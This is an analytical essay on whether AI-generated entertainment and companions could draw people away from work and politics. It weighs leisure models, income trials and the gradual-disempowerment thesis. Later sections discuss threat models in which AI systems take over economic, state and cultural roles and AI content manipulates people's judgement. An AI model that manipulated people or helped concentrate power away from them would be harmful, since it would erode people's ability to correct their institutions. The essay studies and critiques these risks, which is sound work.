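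Quality does not seem to be the main obstacle to AI music. In a blind test that Deezer commissioned, 97% of people could not tell fully AI-generated songs from a human one. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that 74% of streaming users think they have no fully AI-generated music in their playlists, but Deezer's own data show that 57% of people do. So people who say they dislike AI music may listen to it happily when they don't know what it is. If platforms began to recommend such tracks, their share of listening could rise quickly.

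Even if AI-generated songs made up a larger share of listening, people would not necessarily spend more time on leisure, because an AI song played in place of a human one takes up the same time. In Rachel's growth model, extra variety improves leisure, but new tracks add little if almost nobody plays them. People also often listen to music while they work. An endless series or game made for one person would compete more directly with work, but figures on the hours people spend with AI-generated video and games are much harder to find.

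### Companions and political information

AI companions are already common among the young. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (404 Media, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but lonely people may also be more likely to seek out a companion. About 93% of respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most companion users must have had one too.

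These figures count people who have tried an AI companion, so a teenager who tested one for ten minutes counts the same as one who talks to it every night. American time-use diaries show that socializing fell from 41 minutes a day in 2015 to 35 in 2025, but iHeart's summary gives 34 minutes for 2022, so the fall came before most people had access to a capable chatbot. The population average could still hide a change among heavy users.

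People also use AI for political information, which matters because television seems to have lowered American voter turnout mainly by displacing news. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that 21% of American adults had used AI, or planned to use it, to learn about a candidate or ballot issue before the November 2026 midterm elections. AI may leave these people better informed if they would otherwise have read nothing about a local race. If they use it instead of a local newspaper, the effect depends on how good the chatbot's answers are and whether the newspaper can stay in business without those readers.

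The browsing study provides weak evidence that AI replaces some other sources of information. Among households that took up ChatGPT, search engines' share of browsing fell by 18 percentage points and news sites' share fell by 4, while games' share rose by 10. Total browsing grew so much in the same estimates that time on news sites may not have fallen. People may also have asked ChatGPT about the news instead of visiting those sites.

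Jiang and colleagues found that workers in occupations more exposed to AI spent slightly more time on civic activities, which include church, clubs and volunteering. The study covers AI at work up to 2023, when few people had access to AI entertainment.

### Has leisure improved faster than work?

Nobody has measured AI's effect on both the value of a free hour and the wage, but indirect evidence suggests that leisure has not yet improved faster than work. Time spent on games and computers has grown no faster since ChatGPT came out, and AI music makes up a tiny share of the music people hear. The best evidence of extra leisure comes from households that used ChatGPT for chores, but Americans in jobs exposed to AI worked longer hours. For these workers, AI may so far have raised the return to work more than it has improved their free time.

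This judgment applies only to early AI products. The browsing records end in 2024 and Jiang and colleagues' diaries in 2023, when chatbots were much weaker and personalized AI video hardly existed. An effect on a small group, such as young men who are out of work, would also not show up in national averages.

Better data would not be hard to collect. The Bureau of Labor Statistics could give AI companions and AI-generated media their own codes in its time-use diaries, and ask what else people were doing at the same time. With phone records and wages for the same people, researchers could see whether heavy users later cut their working hours, and whether their pay had already stalled.

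Streaming companies could run the most direct test. If Deezer allowed AI tracks into the recommendations of a randomly chosen group of listeners, it could see whether they listened for longer or only replaced other songs with AI tracks. A video or game platform could do the same and ask participants about their working hours.

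## How large the effect of AI entertainment could be

AI entertainment has not visibly changed how much people work, and nobody has tested whether better products would. Any estimate of its possible effect therefore has to start from research on games and television. Aguiar and colleagues' model of young men's leisure is the most useful starting point because it sets out, step by step, how a better pastime could lead to shorter working hours.

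### The race between leisure and wages

Aguiar and colleagues show that people who can choose their hours work up to the point where

q = λ × w

Here w is the hourly wage, λ is the value a person places on an extra dollar, and q is now in units of enjoyment instead of money. Hours therefore fall when

% change in q > % change in w + % change in λ

With λ fixed, this is a race between the value of free time and the wage, and hours fall by the gap multiplied by the Frisch elasticity of 0.86. With the paper's main assumptions, the change in q is

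% change in q ≈ share of free time × shift in demand / 1.19

The shift in demand is the growth in time spent on a pastime beyond what extra free time would explain.

Suppose AI entertainment takes 20% of people's free time and better quality shifts demand for it by 100 log points. One log point is about 1% when changes are small, but 100 log points multiply the time spent by about 2.7. The value of a free hour then rises by 0.20 × 100 / 1.19, or about 17%. At fixed wages, working hours fall by about 14%, or five to six hours of a 40-hour week. If wages also rise by 17%, working hours do not change.

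This scenario goes well beyond anything in the data. Young men spent 7.8% of their leisure time on computing, and better technology shifted their demand for it by 38 log points in a decade. At that pace, a shift of 100 log points would take about 26 years. Even young men without jobs spent only about 14% of their leisure time on computing in 2014–17.

The results for other assumptions are:

| Share of free time | Shift in demand (log points) | Change in q | Hours if wages rise 17% | Hours if wages stay flat | Hours if wages fall 10% |
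|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | +4% | +11% | −4% | −12% |
| 10% | 100 | +8% | +7% | −7% | −16% |
| 20% | 100 | +17% | 0% | −14% | −23% |
| 40% | 100 | +34% | −14% | −29% | −38% |

These are changes in logarithms, which overstate large falls. The −38% in the last row, for example, is an ordinary fall of about 31%.

In the last column, AI improves leisure and also reduces what employers will pay for human work. In the third row, better entertainment accounts for 14 points of the 23-point fall and lower pay for the other 9. Someone looking only at total hours could not tell how much of the fall came from each.

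### People who live on their wages

Holding λ fixed is reasonable for a small change, or for people whose spending does not depend on their own pay. People who live on what they earn have a stronger reason to keep working. Accounting for this halved the estimate for young men in the 2017 draft by Aguiar and colleagues.

A simple case shows how much this could matter for AI entertainment. Suppose people spend exactly what they earn, and that spending 1% less makes an extra dollar worth 1% more to them. The wage then drops out of the calculation:

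% change in hours = −[0.86 / (1 + 0.86)] × % change in q

In the main scenario, hours fall by about 8% instead of 14%. But rising wages no longer prevent the fall, because the income and substitution effects of higher pay cancel out, as in Rachel's growth model. For the same reason, falling wages would not make the fall larger.

So wage growth offers less protection than a simple race between wages and leisure suggests. It keeps people at work if their spending doesn't depend on their wages, but it may have little effect on people who live on what they earn.

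### Why the formula may fail at this scale

The formula is an approximation for small changes. For large ones, the result depends on whether AI entertainment takes 20% of free time before or after it improves. Take a pastime that people tire of as slowly as young men tire of computing. If it starts at 20% of free time, solving the model exactly shows its share growing to 31%, q rising by about 19%, and hours falling by about 17%. If it starts at about 10% and ends at 20%, q rises by only 12% and hours fall by about 10%.

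The 40% row uses about the highest share the model allows. Aguiar and colleagues estimate that a 1% rise in young men's leisure raises their computing time by 2.48%. If computing already took more than about 40% of their leisure, they would have to spend less time on other leisure activities whenever their total leisure grew.

The Frisch elasticity may not hold either, because part of it depends on how many people earn close to their reservation wage. A 17% rise in the value of free time would affect the decisions of people whose pay is much further from that wage, and studies of small wage changes do not measure how many such people there are. On Mas and Pallais's figures, free time would have to become about 70% more valuable before the average unemployed applicant preferred no job to a 40-hour week.

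AI entertainment may also replace other pastimes instead of work. For example, AI series could fill 20% of Americans' free time, about an hour a day, all of it time they now spend watching ordinary television. Free time would then become more attractive only to the extent that the AI series were better than the programs they replaced.

How soon people tire of the new pastime matters even more. For a pastime like young men's computing, quality would have to improve by about two-thirds to shift demand by 100 log points. People tire of television sooner, so the same shift would require an elevenfold improvement. An endless game that responds to the player might plausibly offer a two-thirds improvement, but it is hard to imagine a drama series offering an elevenfold one.

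The model leaves out habit, which could make the effect larger. But Aguiar and colleagues note that people who foresee getting hooked would weigh that before starting, which would limit the effect on them.

The history of television suggests that the main scenario overstates the effect. The scenario implies that about 5% of workers would leave their jobs, or roughly three in every 100 adults if 60 of them work. One more television station in an American city lowered employment by only about a tenth as much. Games may compete with work more strongly than television does, but a fall in hours of a few percent still seems easier to defend than one of 14%.

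### Who pays for the free time

Entertainment may be nearly free, but people who work less still need money for rent and food. If AI makes a country much richer, the government could cover some of these costs with regular payments.

Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, tested monthly cash payments on 3,000 low-income people aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois. Two non-profits gave 1,000 randomly chosen participants $1,000 a month for three years. The other 2,000 received $50 a month as a comparison group. The larger payment was about 40% of the average participant's household income.

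According to the January 2026 revision of the paper, the money lowered employment by 4.1 percentage points (standard error 1.7). Participants worked 1.3 fewer hours a week in the main survey and about 1.5 fewer in a separate time-use survey, a fall of around 5%. Their partners reduced their hours by about as much. Household income from other sources fell by 28 cents for each dollar received.

More of the freed time went to leisure than to any other use. Vivalt and colleagues could rule out even small increases in childcare, exercise, job search and self-improvement. But neither social nor solitary leisure clearly rose on its own, so the trial does not show whether people spent the time in front of screens. Participants felt better in the first year, but the improvement then disappeared.

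The effect on work grew during the trial but may have started to shrink near the end, when participants were looking harder for jobs. They knew the payments would stop, so a permanent income might have led more of them to leave work.

Other American trials do not show the same fall. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), a working paper from the American Enterprise Institute, finds that employment rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points across 30 randomized trials. But Vivalt and colleagues paid more, or for longer, than the recent trials they compare with their own. Two of those trials, which paid $333 and $400 a month, found no clear effect on employment.

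Lottery winners keep their winnings whether or not they continue to work. In *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth*, Golosov, Graber and colleagues (2023) used the tax records of about 90,000 working-age Americans who won at least $30,000 between 1999 and 2016. They compared people who had already won with people who would win later. The winners' wages fell by about 10% in the first year and then slightly further.

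Golosov and colleagues estimate that each extra dollar of unearned income a year lowers household earnings by about 50 cents. The household also pays 10 cents less in tax, so its spending rises by 60 cents. About half of the fall in lottery winners' wages came from people who stopped working, but tax records do not show what those people did with the extra time.

The response is nearly twice as large as in the guaranteed-income trial and about five times as large as the ten cents reported for Swedish lottery winners. Differences in who took part may explain some of the gap with the trial. For every $100 won, households in the top quarter by income cut their yearly earnings by $3.10, while those in the bottom quarter cut theirs by $1.30. But for a prize of the same size, the poorer winners were more than twice as likely to stop working. With an AI dividend, the economy might therefore lose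 more work from the well paid, while more of the low paid left their jobs entirely.

### Support from relatives

Many young men without jobs live with a parent or close relative who supports them. A man whose parents cover the rent can lose his wages without an extra dollar becoming much more valuable to him. The larger estimates hold that value, λ, fixed, so they fit him better than they fit a man who supports himself.

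Housing costs provide better evidence that this support affects work. Penrose (2026), in *Higher rents keep men at home*, studied places where mountains, lakes or coastline limit building, which raises rents for reasons unrelated to local jobs. A 10% rise in rents increased the share of men without college degrees who lived with their parents by 1.1 percentage points. It also lowered the share who were working or looking for work by 0.5 points.

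If rents affected work only by leading men to move back in with their parents, these figures would mean that nearly half of the men who moved back also left the labor force. That seems too many, because the overall difference in labor force participation between men who live with their parents and men who live independently is 20 percentage points. Rents probably discourage work in other ways too, or the estimates are imprecise.

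Penrose told Fortune (2026) that women without college degrees or children at home show patterns much like the men's. Young women spend far less time on games, so support from parents seems to matter even where games are not the attraction. But that support depends on the parents' earnings, which AI could also reduce.

### Shorter weeks or fewer jobs

If people received a payment like the one in the trial and also had the entertainment in the main scenario, adding the two effects suggests they would work 13% to 19% fewer hours, or at most about one working day in five. That combines the trial's 5% fall with the 8% or 14% from better leisure. The sum is crude, since people may find good entertainment more tempting when they have money to live on.

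The economist Alex Tabarrok considers a much larger fall in working time in *AI, Unemployment and Work*, an April 2026 post on the blog Marginal Revolution. He argues that 40% unemployment and a three-day week are roughly the same thing. If 100 people each work five days, they work 500 days in total. The total falls to 300 whether 40 of them lose their jobs or all 100 work three days. In his view, how a society distributes the work determines whether the result is catastrophe or "wonderland", and governments have more control over that distribution than over AI's total effect. They could, for example, declare an AI dividend and create more holidays.

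Tabarrok points out that American working hours have fallen by about 40% since 1870 without a matching rise in unemployment. But according to Fortune (2026), the average American working week has fallen only from 38 hours in 1950 to 34 today.

His arithmetic is correct, but workers' bargaining power can differ even when total hours are the same. When 40% of people are unemployed, an employer can easily replace a worker who asks for more money. If everyone has a job and wants to work only three days, a firm that needs more labor has to offer better pay. A three-day week also cuts weekly pay by 40% at the same hourly wage. Making up the loss would take a two-thirds raise, which workers are unlikely to win if employers have plenty of other applicants.

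Workers' bargaining position also depends on why the week is short. Employers still have to compete for people who choose to work less. But if the week is short because firms need only 60% of the hours and a law spreads the work evenly, giving every employee two extra days off a week, a firm with 100 employees could get the same work done by dismissing 40 and having the rest work full weeks. The workers' position would then depend on the law staying in force.

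So far, some employers have used the time that AI saves to get more work done rather than to shorten hours. Lichtenberg (2026), in *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong, top economist says*, quotes a technology chief whose company did this after cutting eight hours of work to two. Tabarrok acknowledged the difficulty but still expects people to find ways to organize shorter working lives.

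Many low-paid workers could not choose a three-day week even if they wanted one. In the guaranteed-income trial, 44% of participants with jobs said at the start that they would prefer different hours. Most of the later fall in work came from people leaving their main job rather than cutting their hours or giving up a second job. Better leisure could therefore leave some people working full weeks and others not working at all, even if most would have preferred something in between.

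## From less work and voting to less influence

American working hours have fallen by about 40% since 1870. Over the same period, women won the vote, Black Americans in the South became able to use it, and the government began to pay pensions. A population can therefore work much less and still gain influence. The argument that AI will be different depends on why people had influence.

### Why institutions serve people

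Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well because they can't run without people. AI could supply much of what people now provide.

The economy needs workers and customers. In the United States, pay for labor makes up about 60% of GDP, and consumer spending about 70%. Most customers have money to spend because someone pays them to work. If AI does the work, that money goes to whoever owns the AI, and firms have less reason to make what ordinary people want. Firms that insist on human decisions lose business to firms that let AI decide faster. People also have less reason to train for a job that AI may soon do, which gives employers another reason to choose AI. In the paper's illustrative model, wages rise at first and then collapse before AI has taken over every task.

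The state needs taxes, soldiers, officials and people who mostly obey the law without being forced to. Kulveit and colleagues think this need helps explain why governments built schools and extended political rights. Even a dictator relies on police officers who might refuse an order. A government that taxes AI companies and keeps order with AI surveillance could do without much of this cooperation.

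Culture depends on people to pass on ideas and habits, so an idea that badly harms the people who hold it tends to die out with them. This has limited the damage such ideas can do. AI systems can produce and spread ideas whether or not any human community benefits from them, and faster than people can learn to recognize a new kind of manipulation.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that even when a healthy state corrects a bad economy, the correction can move the problem elsewhere. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. People can still buy food, but they now depend on a state that no longer needs their taxes. Meanwhile, AI companies can spend their profits on lobbying and advertising. When people lose influence in one system, such as the economy, it becomes harder for them to keep influence in the others.

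This could happen even if every AI system did what its owner asked. The paper is a chain of reasoning and does not estimate how fast the process would go or how likely it is. *Why do we need social singularity?* objects that the scenario contains feedback that speeds up the loss of influence but none that slows it down, such as resistance from workers. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. The article adds that many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organize, but concedes that the direct effect of machine-breaking was often short-lived. Workers therefore seem likely to resist, but not likely to succeed.

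### The place of entertainment

In the most extreme economic scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people struggle to afford land, energy and even food because AI companies outbid them, while entertainment in "engaging virtual worlds populated by AI personae" stays cheap. Leisure would then have improved faster than work, since a free hour would be worth more while an hour of work earned almost nothing. But better entertainment would not have caused the loss of work.

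The second role is more active. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI content could become a superstimulus, an exaggerated version of something people naturally respond to, far more potent than today's social media. They suggest it could reliably override people's judgement and turn them into passive consumers of culture, but they cite no measurements for this. The evidence on social media shows a much weaker effect. Many participants in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues used social media more than they wanted to, but most of those who received a tool for limiting their use chose to set limits. People who notice their overuse and act on it have not lost their judgement. It would be more worrying if people used AI entertainment for many hours, came to regret it, and still could not keep to their own limits.

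A problem profile by 80,000 Hours, an organization that gives career advice, describes a more ordinary route, in which media companies start with addictive entertainment that later becomes a tool of political persuasion. There is a precedent in Italy, where entertainment on Berlusconi's channels drew older viewers who then stayed for slanted news. An AI companion that someone has talked to every night for three years would have an even stronger hold on that person.

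Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, makes culture the center of the argument. People notice when they lose a job, and they may notice when their vote stops mattering. But culture shapes what people want, so they may not notice when it changes against their interests. Sahoo defines memetic capture as a process in which AI systems take over the making, choosing, passing on and questioning of culture, until culture no longer mainly serves people and they can no longer tell. It happens in three ways:

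- **Production.** AI-generated songs and stories win attention because they are cheap and personal, and human artists can no longer make a living.
- **Selection.** Algorithms decide which songs, stories and ideas reach people.
- **Participation.** AI companions, therapists and tutors replace the people with whom someone would have argued about what matters.

Sahoo considers participation displacement the most serious, because people form and revise their values in conversation with each other. It is also closest to the concerns about leisure, since time with an AI companion can replace an evening with friends or at a branch meeting.

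Sahoo proposes an index to track the change. Its production part is one minus the share of people's attention that goes to AI-made work. With AI tracks at no more than 3% of streams on Deezer, this would still be at least 0.97 for music. The participation part is

participation = time with people / (time with people + time with AI)

where both times count only social interaction. Someone who talks to friends for 35 minutes a day and to a companion for 15 scores 0.7. But someone who gives up friends almost entirely to watch AI-generated drama alone still scores 1, because watching is not social interaction. The index would therefore miss the kind of withdrawal that television caused in Java. The total time people spend with each other would be a better measure.

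The theory is clearer than the evidence for it. Sahoo says that recommendation algorithms have already changed election results and eroded trust in institutions, but cites works from 2014, before most of the events in question. Studies of television do support the more modest claim that entertainment can change people's interest in politics for decades.

### Withdrawal while employers still need people

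As long as firms still want to hire, withdrawal makes workers scarce and pushes up their pay. How far it does so depends on how easily employers can replace them. Suppose people offer 10% fewer hours at any given wage. By ordinary supply and demand,

% change in wage = 10 / (φ + δ)

% change in hours = −δ × 10 / (φ + δ)

where φ is the Frisch elasticity and δ is the percentage by which employers cut hours when the wage rises by 1%. The easier it is to use a machine instead, the larger δ is. With φ at 0.86, as in Aguiar and colleagues' study, and three illustrative values of δ, the results are:

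| Replacing workers is | δ | Wage | Hours worked | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.5 | +7.4% | −3.7% | +3.7% |
| Moderately easy | 1 | +5.4% | −5.4% | 0% |
| Very easy | 5 | +1.7% | −8.5% | −6.8% |

Working less makes people less relevant only where AI is already a close and cheap substitute for them. In that case, wages hardly rise, and the economy uses less human labor. If workers are hard to replace, they end up with more money for less work, which is not disempowerment.

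Better entertainment can speed up automation by raising wages. Suppose the warehouse worker earns $18 an hour and a robot that does the same work costs $30 an hour. Entertainment improves, the staff now want $21 to keep coming in, and the employer pays it. Robots then get cheaper by 10% a year, and the firm buys them once they cost less than $21. Without the raise, it would have waited until they cost less than $18, about a year and a half later. If the cost of robots halved every year, the difference would be less than three months.

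The faster AI improves, the less it matters whether people wanted to keep working. This seriously weakens the idea that leisure could be a separate route to economic irrelevance. At most, leisure brings forward the replacement of workers that falling costs would have caused anyway.

But workers may be unusually well placed to bargain for some years before AI replaces them, because wages rise before they collapse in the model of Kulveit and colleagues. The blogger thezvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, points out that people's power over institutions includes the ability to "not be around to do the work," alongside strikes, rebellions and votes. People lose that ability once AI can do the work. Before then, workers could use it to win a share in the ownership of AI companies, or a guaranteed income that later governments would find hard to cut.

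Staying home does not win such things, because people who choose leisure over work leave employers with fewer workers, as strikers do, but make no demands. A labor shortage may raise pay without anyone organizing, but a new law needs people who go to meetings, and better entertainment competes for that time. The greatest harm from better leisure in these years might be that people fail to use an advantage while they have it. No study has tested this, but it is consistent with the decline of local groups in Java.

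### When AI replaces workers anyway

Once AI can do a job for less than any person would accept, it no longer matters how many people want the job. Entertainment could still affect what happens next, by making people less inclined to resist or by letting their skills lapse.

Even in the best case, the evidence that entertainment reduces resistance is mixed. West German television made East Germans more content and less likely to apply to leave, but it did not save their government. Jacobs provides some evidence on how today's workers might respond. Those who value their job mainly for the pay, the group most drawn to leisure, were also the most negative about AI's effect on politics. They favored redistribution more than other workers did and were the keenest to dismantle existing political institutions. If entertainment does calm people, the effect might therefore be largest among those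 who would otherwise push hardest for change.

Other workers value their job for its purpose, its status or the company it provides. When they expected AI to harm jobs in their own industry, their pessimism about politics rose more steeply than it did among people who work for the money. A good series does not replace a sense of purpose or the respect of colleagues, so it seems less likely to calm them. These are correlations from one survey, and people who say they are angry do not always act. Still, they suggest that not everyone in a displaced population would be passive.

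In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) is concerned about the loss of skills. Krook imagines an AI that acts in people's best interests and makes better decisions than they do. People then let it choose their meals, jobs and partners, because choosing for themselves would lead to worse results. Over time they lose the ability to think critically, make decisions and care for others. Krook compares the outcome to a conservatorship, a legal arrangement in which a guardian runs the life of someone who can't run it themselves. Krook assumes that these skills would fade and doesn't measure whether they do.

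Heavy use of entertainment is different from handing over decisions, but it can also leave people with less practice. Chinese students who used their phones more got lower grades, and Italians who had early access to commercial television as small children were worse with numbers as adults. In both cases, the main effect was probably that people never acquired some skills. Adults who already have a trade or know how to run a meeting may keep those skills for longer.

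*Brainrot* (2026) treats deskilling and addiction together as neglected risks of AI. It observes that most policy proposals to curb social media addiction do not cover AI services. A law that limited scrolling feeds for teenagers might therefore not apply to AI companions or endless AI-generated games.

### Political power without a job

Retired people are the most familiar example of a group that has influence without working. In the 2024 presidential election, 74.7% of Americans aged 65 or older voted (USAFacts, *How many Americans voted in 2024?*), compared with 65.3% of all citizens of voting age (U.S. Census Bureau, *2024 Presidential Election Voting and Registration Tables Now Available*, 2025). Older people also watch the most television. These figures suggest that neither leaving work nor watching a lot of television is enough to end a person's interest in voting.

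The comparison is limited because older people differ from younger ones in many ways besides free time. Many have lived in one place for years, have voted all their lives and receive a public pension that they want to protect. Most retirees also spent decades at work. A 22-year-old who never starts a job would have none of this.

Work may also teach people things they use as voters. *The Division of Understanding* (2026) models how jobs determine what citizens know about the way society runs. In its example of a port, if AI takes over the inspections, people still coordinate the port and have to understand how its parts fit together. If AI takes over the coordination instead, people have narrower jobs and learn less. Political knowledge can therefore fall even if every displaced worker finds another job. By the same reasoning, people who stop working would no longer learn from work, though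 the loss would be small for someone whose job taught them little.

The guaranteed-income trial by Vivalt and colleagues is a better test than retirement because it assigned the money at random. Participants worked one or two hours less a week, which adds up to 50 to 100 hours a year, far more than voting takes. *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior* followed the same people and found no effect on political participation or engagement. Richer Americans vote more than poorer ones, but the trial's results rule out an effect as large as that gap would suggest. Trust in government and support for democracy did not change either.

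Participants in the trial worked less and had more leisure, but they did not become less likely to vote. This counts against the prediction that such a change would reduce voting. The trial also gives little support to the hope that citizens with more free time will spend it on politics. However, the change in hours was small and came from extra income, so the trial cannot show what would happen if people had the same income and far better entertainment.

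OpenResearch's *Key Findings*, which draws on interviews with participants, helps to explain the stability. People who became more active often did so because of someone they had met. One woman made a politically active friend while volunteering at a clinic and began going to political events with her. People who had withdrawn from politics described it as hostile, stressful or pointless, and some said they lacked the energy or knowledge to follow it. More free time would not by itself solve most of these problems. If friends are what bring people into politics, solitary pastimes may reduce participation more than the time spent on them would suggest.

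Retirees and trial participants also live in a society where most other adults work. Governments still need those workers' taxes and cooperation, and the rules that protect the workers' votes also protect everyone else's. So these cases show that a person can keep political influence without a job, but they cannot show that a whole population could.

Rentier states, whose governments live mainly on income such as oil revenue and need little tax from their citizens, come closer to testing that. Kulveit and colleagues cite them as evidence that governments become less responsive when they depend less on their people. They add that such a government can use its wealth to keep the army and the elite loyal. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing the use of AI, predicts the same for states that live on taxes from AI companies. It argues that such taxes should be in place before governments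 lose their reasons to care for citizens.

The paper says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. In the Gulf monarchies, foreigners do most of the private-sector work, while the state supports citizens with public jobs, subsidies and free services. Many citizens live comfortably but have little power to change their government. The paper's error obscures this arrangement, which is useful to study because it resembles a world in which AI does the work and people live on payments. One difference is that the foreign workers are people, and they have very few rights.

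Such wealth does not have to end democracy. Norway has earned enormous sums from oil and remains one of the most democratic countries in the world. But it was a democracy long before it found oil, while the Gulf states were monarchies before they became rich. Scholars usually conclude that outside income strengthens whatever institutions a country already has. If so, a country with strong courts and elections might keep them after AI takes over most work. But Norway's government still depends on its citizens as workers, soldiers and officials, and an AI-run state might not.

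thezvi does not consider the connection between taxation and representation crucial, and refers to Mitt Romney's remark as a presidential candidate about the 47% of Americans who paid no income tax. Those people could still vote. thezvi thinks ordinary people have little influence anyway, and that it comes mainly from the trouble they could cause. By contrast, *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes giving AI agents a legal form similar to companies, argues that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, so the protection against political disempowerment has to be political.

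Voting gives citizens influence only because officials, judges and soldiers accept the result, and because a government that ignored it would face strikes and protests. If AI systems controlled by a few people did those jobs, elections could continue while their results mattered less. How far this goes would depend mainly on who controls the government, courts and military, and much less on how citizens spend their free time.

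thezvi quotes a more basic objection from the economist Tyler Cowen: "When were humans ever in control to begin with?" No single person or group has ever controlled all of society. thezvi replies that people's choices still shaped the results, because little could happen without their cooperation. When a system failed people badly enough, it stopped working, and they could replace it. The important loss would be this ability to force a correction, which a society can lose even if nobody was ever in charge.

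### Habit, lost skills and the way back

A loss of influence is much less serious if people can reverse it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses reversibility as the test of permanent disempowerment. People often delegate decisions while keeping the power to change the rules or take the decisions back, and the danger comes when they lose that power permanently.

Economists use the word hysteresis for an effect that outlasts its cause. Better entertainment could produce it through leisure capital, the skills, equipment, friends and attachments that people build up in a pastime and that make them enjoy it more. A man who has played the same online game for ten years would lose his rank and team by stopping, so he may want a higher wage to go back to work even if the game has not improved. AI companions could create even more of this capital, because a companion can remember years of conversations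 that a new friend would not know about.

The available evidence suggests that most adults go back when conditions change. Participants in the social media experiment had mostly returned to their old use six weeks after the payments ended. The young men in Kimbrough's study who played more than the previous generation had lost most of that difference by age 25. In the guaranteed-income trial, the payments lengthened spells without work only modestly, from 7.8 months to 8.6.

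The effects may last longer in children. Italians who had early access to entertainment television before the age of 10 were still less interested in politics as adults. OpenResearch cites earlier work that found many political attitudes form early in life and then change little. If so, a generation that grows up with AI entertainment could carry its effects for decades, even if people who start at 40 can easily stop.

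But people can return to work or politics only if they still have a role there. A company that has bought warehouse robots will not remove them just because its former staff are bored with leisure. *Why do we need social singularity?* describes how sunk costs and routines can lock a society into an early choice. Permanent steps would include automating the army, changing the constitution or transferring most property to companies that AI runs. Entertainment can't bring about any of these, so it could contribute to a permanent loss of influence only by distracting people while someone else takes such a step. The timing of the distraction could therefore matter more than its length, since even ten years of it would do little lasting political damage if nothing irreversible happened in that time.

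### Could the loss be harmless?

A group can lose relative power without becoming worse off. English landowners lost much of their political influence to industrialists, but many of them stayed rich, and their descendants live longer and more comfortably than medieval lords did. Few people regret the change. Perhaps humanity could lose power in the same way, with AI systems running most of the economy and people living well on what they own.

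Kulveit and colleagues cite the same history for the opposite purpose, referring to an essay in which Beren Millidge argues that owning capital did not keep the aristocracy in power when the economy changed quickly. The two readings agree on the events but disagree about whether power or comfort was at stake. The landowners stayed comfortable because the new elite lived under the same laws and wanted them to protect property. Landowners' children could also become lawyers or marry into industrial families. If AI surpassed people at every kind of work, they would have no such way to join the new elite.

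Defenders of the benign view answer that law already protects the weak. Retired people live on savings without fear that the young will seize their savings, though the young easily could. This is true today, but even strong laws help only while whoever enforces them wants to. The workers, judges and police officers who uphold pensioners' rights expect to grow old themselves. AI systems, and the few people who might control them, would not have that reason to protect everyone else's property, and they might have uses for the land and energy.

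The objection also has a moral version. If AI systems have experiences and interests, a future they mostly run might be good even if people have less influence in it. 80,000 Hours accepts that some forms of disempowerment could look like a utopia, or that humanity might choose AI systems as worthy successors, but it worries about a handover that few people intended, perhaps to systems that experience nothing.

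A contented population might also approve of its own loss of influence. Krook argues that no benefit can make up for a loss of autonomy, and compares such people to the "happy slave" cited by defenders of American slavery. The comparison is weak for entertainment, because slaveholders used force and had strong reasons to lie about how their victims felt, whereas someone who watches a series can turn it off. Krook's principle is also too broad, because people often have good reasons to give up some autonomy, as they do when they take a job or hire a doctor.

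Sahoo gives a more careful answer, that people's approval is poor evidence if the product has shaped what they want. But this reasoning could dismiss any approval. If complaints show that AI culture does harm and contentment shows that it has captured people, nothing could count against the theory. Sahoo recognizes part of this problem. Under the proposed rules, citizens' assemblies would set limits on AI culture, but if a community freely chose more of it, Sahoo would respect the choice while keeping the means to reverse it.

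Experiments could help settle the dispute. *Who's in Charge?* argues that relying on AI is a problem only when it distorts people's picture of reality, gives them values that are not really their own or leads them to act against their values. Researchers could pay a random group of people to give up AI entertainment for several months, long enough for their habits to change, and then ask what they want. If they chose to return to it and still approved of its role in their lives, it would be hard to call them captured. Their approval would be weaker evidence if they had not understood how much political influence they were giving up.

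### What to look for

The ways in which entertainment could contribute to disempowerment predict different things.

| Version of the threat | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Better leisure draws people out of work, and AI fills the gap | Firms can't fill vacancies at the going wage, then automate those jobs first | Pay rises in the jobs people leave, and workers return |
| AI replaces workers, and entertainment weakens their resistance | Displaced workers with better AI entertainment vote, protest and organize less than similar workers without it | Both groups resist equally |
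| Habit and lost skills make the change last | People stay away from work and politics after good jobs return | Most people come back within a year or two |
| AI takes over culture without people noticing | People who take a long break from AI entertainment no longer want the role it had in their lives | People still want it after the break |
| Governments neglect people whose work they don't need | Rights and benefits shrink as AI's share of tax revenue grows, even where democracy was strong | Citizens without jobs keep winning elections and getting what they voted for |

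Falling working hours are consistent with both the first version and ordinary displacement. Vacancies are the most useful sign for telling them apart. If people are leaving work because their free time has improved, employers will advertise and find too few applicants, whereas if AI is replacing them, many people will apply for each job that remains.

The resistance version would be the easiest to test soon. AI games and companions will reach some places and age groups before others, as television did, and some of those places will also lose jobs to AI. Researchers could compare turnout, union membership and protests in towns that lost similar numbers of jobs but got AI games and companions at different times.

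Evidence about how governments treat people may come too late, because a state might keep treating them well until it no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues therefore suggest measuring AI's share of GDP separately from labor and capital, along with the share of major company decisions that AI systems make. Both shares could rise for years before anyone lost a right or a benefit, which would give people time to act while employers and governments still needed them.
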